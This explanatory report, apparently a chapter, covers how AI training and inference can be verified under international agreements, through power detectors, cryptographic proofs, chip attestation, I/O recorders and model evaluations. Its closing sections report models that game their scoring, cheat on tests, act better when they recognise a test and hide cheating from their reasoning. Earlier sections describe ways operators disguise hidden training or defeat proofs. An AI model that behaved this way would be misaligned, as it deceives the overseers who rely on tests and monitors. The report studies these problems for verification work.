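A verifier cannot collect examples of a disguise nobody has thought of yet. Kimpson therefore built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, and it flags anything that looks different. This approach resembles an option Scher and Thiergart thought might be feasible, in which the verifier has temporary access to the operator's systems. It also makes training harder to hide, because the operator has to make it look like the declared work, not merely unlike training.

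The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded these on one H200 with an external probe, and used some of the recordings to train the detector to recognize normal current. Kimpson used other recordings to set the threshold above which a five-second window counted as abnormal. The detector raised an alarm only when three of five overlapping windows were abnormal, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

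Recordings from a separate test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the detector caught all of them, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

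All 188 episodes used the same general kind of disguise, and Kimpson's recordings did not include the hardest disguise from the two earlier studies. Kimpson also did not test an operator that adjusted its methods to defeat this detector. The model had 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as the trillion-parameter model in the training-run example, and ran on a single GPU. The margin was also thin, with permitted work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale and all other work between 0.66 and 0.71.

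The method depends on its reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the detector may treat that activity as a violation. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. Such a detector is useless, but the verifier can see immediately that something is wrong.

In the other kind of failure, the detector looks from outside like a working one with an honest operator. With one faulty set of reference recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Reference recordings that contained hidden training also kept it from detecting training.

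Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and make sure no training takes place during them. Warhead inspectors similarly have to make sure their reference warhead is genuine. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector with a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days. Inspectors can run known training on the chip from time to time to see whether the detector responds. This test has to resemble the training an operator might hide, since some blinded detectors still caught obvious training.

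Recording on the operator's own chips is inconvenient, but a detector built from recordings of other chips may not work on them. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and applied them to the new recordings. The version whose data included disguised training detected all three hidden runs in one group, but it also flagged every window of permitted prompt reading. The version built only from ordinary work flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted from either version which mistake it would make.

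An alarm from Kimpson's detector indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be AI training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It therefore suits an agreement in which the operator must declare everything it runs. That might be practical for a data centre that serves a few models, but a commercial cloud has many customers whose programs change daily. Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording grows with the number of declared activities.

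### Measuring a whole data centre

Electricity records can help a verifier find a data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a meter on a known data centre's power supply could also show that the centre is training a model. One meter would be far easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip.

The method relies on chips being synchronized during training. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results before any of them can continue. Their combined power draw is high while they calculate and lower while they communicate, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips running models for customers process requests that arrive at different times, so their combined power draw usually has no such rhythm.

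The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or part of the network slows down. To track it, Kimpson and colleagues use a sonar method for following a drifting tone. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices and measure how strong each frequency is in each slice. They then search for the strongest path from slice to slice, penalizing sudden jumps in frequency. A path that stays strong for the whole five minutes suggests training.

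In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, the high and low phases largely cancelled out and detection fell to 32%.

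Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations of disguise and strength, the method still detected training in at least 95% of windows. The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of windows, but the method caught 87% of such runs by combining evidence over a full day. With this disguise, the researchers needed 93% more computation to train a small language model to the same quality.

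All these detection rates come from simulated power readings, because companies keep measurements from real data centres secret. The model of training power came from other researchers, who based it on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference themselves and did not check it against real recordings. The detector identifies training by its steady rhythm, which their simulated inference lacks. They acknowledge that some real inference may have such a rhythm, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents.

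Tests on a single chip cannot fill this gap in the evidence, because the large power swings occur when many chips pause together. On one A100, an older data-centre GPU, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Operators may install equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to protect the electricity grid, which would weaken the signal at the main meter. The verifier would then need a second meter closer to the chips.

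### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

A detector that recognises training may not show whether a run exceeds a limit on total computation, because small, permitted runs and large, forbidden ones may produce similar patterns. Measuring total computation shows how much work the chips did but not what kind. In the earlier example of a data centre running at full power without a declaration, a meter could support the estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP but could not test the operator's claim that the chips were serving customers. A detector could test that claim but could not show whether the chips had carried out one large training run or many small ones.

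In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive a limit on how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter. They assume that the operator did the work it declared, and ask how much more it could have done without using a suspicious amount of energy.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers, on the numbers themselves and on the speed of the chip's clock. The verifier may know only that a declared operation takes between r_lo and r_hi units of energy. If the operator declared D operations, an honest run could have used as much as r_hi × D, so the verifier must accept any total up to that amount. But the declared work may have used only r_lo × D. The difference could have powered hidden work:

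spare energy = (r_hi − r_lo) × D

If a hidden operation takes at least r_cov units, the operator could have performed at most (r_hi − r_lo) × D / r_cov of them. Dividing by the number of operations that the machine could do in the same period turns this into a share of its capacity. The declared work as a share of capacity is the utilisation, h, so the limit becomes

hidden share ≤ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + overhead term

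The overhead term exists because a chip uses some energy even when it is not calculating, and the verifier does not know exactly how much. The term equals the uncertainty in that energy, divided by r_cov and by the machine's capacity.

Suppose an operator declares half its capacity (h = 0.5), a declared operation takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one takes at least 0.8. The first term is 0.5 × 0.4/0.8, or 0.25. Even with no uncertainty about overhead, the operator could hide work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

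Hidden work also has to fit into the time left free by declared work. If the operator in this example declares 90% of its capacity, the first term rises to 0.45, but only 10% of the machine's time remains. If hidden operations run at the same speed as declared ones, the operator can hide the most work when it declares two thirds of its capacity, because the energy and the free time then each allow a hidden share of one third.

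Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 GPUs. A declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the least energy a hidden operation used was 0.51 picojoules. The worst case is when the operator declares 42% of capacity. The first term is then 0.42 × 1.09/0.51, or about 0.90, and the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the researchers count capacity in the declared number format, and the chip can perform some other kinds of arithmetic faster.

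| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the chip's clock speed, and the energy cost of the declared work from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two samples of real AI work | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was working throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

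The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, because a single run may not be able to combine all the conditions that favour the operator. In their runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy that an honest operator could have used. The true worst case on these chips therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and a power meter with so little other information is a weak check.

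The lower figures depend on conditions that verifiers cannot yet meet. Verifiers have no reliable way to observe the clock speed, and without it, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's hardware using almost the same energy as the operator's. The researchers confirmed this to within 2% to 3% for chips of the same model, but not across different models or cooling systems. The largest later improvement comes from a more realistic assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The operations that used the least energy in the measurements did nothing useful, while real AI work took about five times as much energy per operation.

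Whether a limit of 0.059 is low enough depends on the size of the training run that the rule is meant to catch. The operator with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 8% of a year's chip-hours for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 5.9% would just rule that run out. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take less than 1%, so even the best limit would be too loose. This comparison assumes that the result for one chip holds for a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that, because an operator with many chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them. They also read energy use from the chip's own counter, whereas a verifier would need an external meter, which would have its own errors.

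### False alarms across 10,000 chips

A detector that works well on one chip can overwhelm inspectors with false alarms when it runs on thousands. Kimpson observed one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,140 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of the half-minute windows in which a GPU isn't training. If the verifier treated every flagged window as an alarm, a GPU that never trained would cause about 3.7 false alarms over the 120 windows in an hour, and 10,000 such GPUs would cause almost 37,000.

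The estimate of 1,140 false alarms an hour for 10,000 GPUs is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm on Kimpson's test day. If false alarms occur at random, the standard 95% range after seeing one is 0.025 to 5.6 in the same period, which scales to about 30 to 6,300 an hour for 10,000 GPUs.

The kind of work matters too. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm came. The detector monitored only 28 minutes of answer generation that day and no prompt reading. It raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but by Kimpson's calculation this is still compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour. Across 10,000 busy GPUs, that rate would produce 63,000 alarms an hour.

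Verifiers could reduce the problem by pooling alarms from many chips. Suppose a false alarm lasts ten seconds and each GPU has one every 8.8 hours. At any moment, about three of the 10,000 GPUs would be giving a false alarm. If alarms on different chips were independent, the chance of finding 20 or more in alarm at a given moment would be less than one in a billion. A verifier could therefore investigate only when at least 20 chips raised alarms together. This would miss little, because at the speed assumed for the training-run rule, 20 chips working for a whole year could perform only about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below either threshold.

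Pooling readings over time also helps. Testing each five-minute window separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. Kimpson and colleagues instead score each window by how unusual it is. The score is 1/(2√p), where p is the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. A window with a p of 0.01 scores 5, and the least suspicious possible window scores 0.5. The verifier multiplies the scores from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

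Five windows in a row that each count as 5 multiply to 3,125, so the alarm would come within 25 minutes. On honest work, the low numbers offset the occasional high ones, and the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues saw three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work, which is consistent with that limit.

Both kinds of pooling work only if false alarms are largely independent. A single background load that repeats for weeks could cause false alarms in many windows. An update to the operator's software could change the current on thousands of chips at once, and the resulting alarms would look much like the start of a large training run.

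## Checking what a declared computation did without seeing its contents

Power readings may reveal that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the operator has correctly declared the model, data and length of training. The operator could prove its declaration by handing over the model's parameters (weights), the training data and the code, but no developer would give those to a rival. The verifier therefore needs proof of the declared computation that does not reveal the weights, data or code. The same applies when the operator declares which model produced a set of outputs.

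Most methods start with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If an operator gives the verifier a model's hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, the operator cannot later substitute a different model, because the hashes would not match.

### Running a sample again

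Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Under a re-execution scheme, the operator commits to every checkpoint, to the training data in the order it was used, and to its software and settings. The verifier then picks random segments of the training, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The operator sends the material for those segments to a computing facility that both sides trust. The facility repeats the training for each segment and tells the verifier only whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

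If a fraction f of the segments is false, n random checks find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, a similar chance requires about 3,200 checks.

The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, but longer segments take more computation to check. If an operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them means redoing 3% of the run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that would take 1,000 chips 87 days. With a million segments, 300 checks would take the same chips 21 hours, but the operator of a 100-day run would have to save a checkpoint every nine seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, the checkpoints would fill two million terabytes.

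The verifier must choose the sample after the operator has committed to its records, and the operator must not be able to influence the choice. A set of 300 checks misses a false record like the one in the first example about 5% of the time, so an operator that could secretly redraw the sample would need about 20 attempts, on average, to find one that missed every false segment.

### Proof-of-learning and its successors

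In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this method called proof-of-learning, meant to let a developer prove that it had trained a model rather than stolen it. The verifier would repeat the training steps that had changed the model most. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

Other researchers soon disproved this. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues forged records that passed the checks and took much less computation to produce than real training. Fang and colleagues found further weaknesses in 2023 and concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Forgery is possible partly because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same result, so the verifier has to accept results that are merely close.

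Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to international agreements in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his proposal, each AI chip occasionally records a hash of the model parameters in its memory. Inspectors collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the operator has to match each one to a declared training run that the verifier can partly repeat. Because inspectors start from the chips, the operator also has to explain work it did not declare. But the chips' records must be accurate, and Kimpson and colleagues note that no monitoring software can yet prove its own integrity to an outsider.

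Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then developed tests of whether a model had learned from the declared data. The tests rely partly on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. On small language models, they caught every published attack on proof-of-learning, but they might not catch new ones. No single method has replaced proof-of-learning. Later research has concentrated on checking inference, which takes less compute to repeat, and on cryptographic proofs that need no tolerance for error.

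### Why a repeated calculation gives a different answer

Chips round the numbers they work with, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once.

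These differences are tiny, but one changed token can alter all the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the highest-scoring token.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each output departs from what the verifier would expect. A language model gives every possible next token a score. To vary its answers, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. The verifier runs the operator's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

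gap = highest total − total of the token the operator reported

The gap is zero when both sides choose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens almost tie, so the gaps in honest runs are small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, allowing false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches. Some providers save money by storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. The method detected this almost perfectly from about 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when a provider made the subtler change of storing the model's record of the conversation less precisely.

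Detection was worse when the honest runs came from two types of GPU. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the normal variation between chips hid the two smallest changes, a slight increase in randomness and a fault affecting one token in a hundred. The method detected both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. An agreement could require them to match, but the shared facility would need new equipment whenever operators changed theirs.

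These experiments simulated careless or dishonest companies, not a state trying to defeat the test. Karvonen and colleagues did include one simple attack. Under it, a test that ignored the seed did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The verifier may eventually be able to demand an exact match. Inference can already produce the same result every time if the chips, software and groups of requests are identical. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published software in April 2026 that reportedly achieves this for its V4 model with little loss of speed. Repeating training exactly is harder because each step starts from the previous step's result, so small differences build up.

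### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, so it doesn't require a facility that can be trusted with the weights, as re-execution does. The operator commits to the weights, writes the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers, and proves that all the equations hold.

Much of a model's computation consists of long sums, which the verifier can check without redoing them. A method called sumcheck tests a sum of 2^30 terms, about a billion, in 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the operator replies with a short formula that must agree with its previous answer. An operator that starts with a false total has only a tiny chance of keeping its answers consistent. For functions that are not sums, the operator proves that each result appears in an agreed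 table.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the resources that such systems require, as reported by their developers. The table combines some of these figures with results for two newer systems, Sable and FlashProve.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Inference on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Yes |
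| Sable | Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Inference on up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | About 110 tokens a second | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited kind of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | Most of one 512-token test of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Yes |

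Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. It handled about 40 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM did in 2024. Each system ran on a single GPU, but the comparison is rough because the GPUs differed, and part of the gain came from FlashProve's newer chip. FlashProve used 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, or 94 times under the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds.

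FlashProve applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which companies don't normally use. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with this version's preferred tokens, and none matched completely. An honest company would therefore have to change the model it serves before it could prove its replies. By default, each proof also covers only one token of the reply.

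A proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens. Solberg reports that the system's whole-number model chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose secret weights. The method therefore suits models whose weights are already public, which are not the ones rivals most want to protect.

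Several methods use less computation but provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. It is faster because it replaces cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how well different models can be told apart. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving a random sample of the calculations that a company's normal software performs. At the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation behind every reply and still pass. This check may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for an agreement between rivals.

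Proving training is harder still. Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA took about a thousand times as long as running the step, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At that ratio, proving a whole training run would take as long as a thousand runs. If the run were divided into a million segments, proving 300 of them would take about 30% as long as the run itself. Both estimates assume that the method would work for full training and for much larger models. None of the training systems that Xia and colleagues list goes beyond 13 billion parameters.

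*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor has chosen, without checking the training steps. The computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of training. But the score doesn't show how much computation the training took, so this method could not enforce a compute threshold.

### A valid proof for a hollow model

A proof of inference shows that the committed weights produce the given output, but Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that it does not show how much work the operator did. They constructed weights that make a large declared model give the same answers as a much smaller one. A provider that keeps such weights secret could run the small model, charge for the large one and still supply valid proofs, without breaking the cryptography. The attack does not apply if the weights must match a public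 model.

Customers could be overcharged, and an operator could also deceive a verifier that uses compute accounting by claiming more chip-hours than its declared inference needed and using the spare ones for a hidden training run. The operator would have to do the full calculation only for the replies that the verifier selected for proof. Gong and colleagues suggest that telemetry or tests of the model's behaviour might expose a hollow model, but they did not try either.

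### Trusting the chip

On-chip attestation takes much less computation than cryptographically proving every calculation. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signature. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash. If the verifier has approved that software, the signature is evidence that the chip is running it. The approved software could count operations or confirm which model produced an output. Nvidia has sold GPUs with this feature since the H100, mainly so that cloud customers can protect their data from the company that owns the machines.

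An operator with physical control of the machines is harder to guard against. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks, but a state could carry them out without time pressure in its own data centre.

In 2025, James Petrie and Onni Aarne proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add physical protection. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the chip's work and block anything that broke the agreed rules. The parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware. Companies already make some of the parts, but nobody has shown that a complete system can withstand an attack by a state.

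Even with a perfect enclosure, countries would still have to trust the chip's maker, because attestation, as Song notes, moves trust to the maker's keys and software. China would have to believe that an American company had not given the US government a copy of the keys or a back door. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The United States would have the same doubts about attestations from Huawei's chips. Inspecting the design and the factory would help, but in a 2026 survey Ilhan and colleagues found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

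### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Their device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and handle traffic in four steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can fill in freely, since an operator could hide messages there. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the replacement.
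2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to send messages through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

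Both sides can check the device because its connections are optical fibres. A passive splitter, which contains no processor, sends part of the light down a second fibre. The operator uses one splitter to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier uses others to confirm that the device cleans and hashes the traffic correctly. The warhead information barriers described earlier, by contrast, depend on electronics that both sides have to trust.

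Hashes can still reveal short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could recover most sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

The operator would also have to keep everything it sent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1.26 million terabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage would greatly reduce the amount spent on drives.

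Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. Stock exchanges and armed forces already use equipment that performs some of the device's functions at full speed. The researchers expect a small team to need a few months to produce a demonstration, and they want security specialists to attack the device before anyone relies on it.

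The largest remaining leak is in the model's replies. Repeating the same inference does not always give exactly the same output, so the verifier has to tolerate some differences, and an operator could hide information in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents checks that reduce this leak by a factor of more than 200 for one 30-billion-parameter model. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a leak of about 0.1 bits per token would remain. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is serving customers and the operator controls every reply. Exactly repeatable inference would remove most of the leak.

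### Proof of declared work and the search for hidden work

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to stop results from leaving the building, not to prevent hidden work, so an operator could still train a forbidden model and use it inside. If the model was used to answer a few important questions, the answers might fit through a very small leak. An operator that disguised messages as ordinary hardware failures could send about 1,000 bits a day, roughly a short paragraph. The operator could also carry a hard drive out, so the plan also depends on guards and physical inspections.

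Re-execution, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation leave the same gap. They can confirm that declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. The operator with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the verifier confirms declared work that used 60% of them, the remaining 350 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is enough for five runs of 10^26 FLOP.

To close the gap, the verifier needs a reliable total for the building's capacity and has to account for nearly all of it. Re-execution helps because the facility can time the declared work on the same kind of chip, which makes it harder for the operator to exaggerate how long it took. It would also support the limits that Kimpson and colleagues derived for power meters on the assumption that the declared work ran. Cankaya and colleagues are designing additional recorders for the cables between chips, which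 a large hidden training run would have to use to send its data. None of these methods covers chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

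## What outside evaluators can learn from an AI model and its developer

Even after a verifier confirms that a declared training run used 10^26 FLOP, someone has to test the resulting model to find out what it can do. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and end up with models with different abilities, for instance because one of them removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. A model's abilities also grow after the main run, when its developer trains it on particular tasks, connects it to other software or gives it more time to work on each answer.

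An evaluator who sees a model complete a task knows that the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have given the model poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations consisted of putting questions to a model as if it were a chatbot. That approach would underestimate what an agent can do when it works for hours with other software.

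Tests of what a model will do have a different weakness, which is that they can miss rare misbehavior. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. A model that handles a million tasks a day could therefore misbehave up to about 3,000 times. This limit applies only if the tests resemble the model's real work.

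Nuclear inspectors can check a physical measurement against an objective standard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say they know of no equivalent check that would detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What ordinary users can get the model to do | Abilities that safeguards block |
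| Queries with safeguards removed | What someone who stole the model or defeated its safeguards could do | Abilities that the evaluator fails to draw out or the model conceals |
| Reasoning records | Plans and suspicions that the model writes down | Anything it does not write down |
| Weights and internal activity | How the model reacts to further training, and signals inside it that its answers do not reveal | What many of those signals mean |
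| Presence inside the developer during training | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and whether staff follow safety rules | Models and records that the developer does not disclose |

Many safeguards are programs, separate from the model, that block dangerous requests and answers. When a safeguard blocks either, an evaluator who can only send queries cannot tell whether the model could have answered correctly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors test versions without safeguards when they estimate the worst a system could do.

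A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that deeper access helps evaluators. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. Only one team had the lower level of access, so skill or luck may explain part of the difference. The experiment also does not show whether the weights or the data helped more, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

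Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass the test. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes researchers at Google DeepMind describing a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations on protected chips that hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that those trials used only small systems not in commercial service.

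### What evaluators have found

Two government bodies do much of this testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025. Both rely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to compel cooperation, and that nobody has established how Britain would check compliance if a developer stopped cooperating.

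The UK institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined up to December 2025, but this was getting harder. For questions about biological weapons, getting around them took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the institute had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards every week since May 2025, with tools unavailable to the public.

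CAISI needed no permission to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to defeat safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is not a neutral examiner of Chinese technology, but other researchers can repeat the test on the same weights, which they couldn't do if the developer kept the model secret.

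Private evaluators have examined developers' arguments as well as their models. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models (METR, *Featured Research*). In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025).

This kind of access lets a reviewer challenge a company's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size and questions.

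Later that month METR published a wider study of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that run them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their reasoning. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence it made public but had no editorial control.

### Why test results can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and OpenAI reported on a method of training models not to break rules covertly. The method reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, and they broke fewer rules in those cases. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. In one experimental OpenAI training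 run, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The size of the resulting error depends on how often models recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, an evaluator will see misbehaviour in about 8.1% of tests, not far from the true rate of 10%. If it recognises 90%, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 1.9%. Evaluators cannot tell from the measured figures which case is closer to reality, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

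Cheating can greatly distort a measurement of ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is obviously right, because finding a flaw in a test takes skill, though not the skill the test was meant to measure. If a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, this choice could determine whether the model was legal.

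The third problem is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Developers can also cause this by accident. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, and the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

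Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI gave a small number of its staff a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

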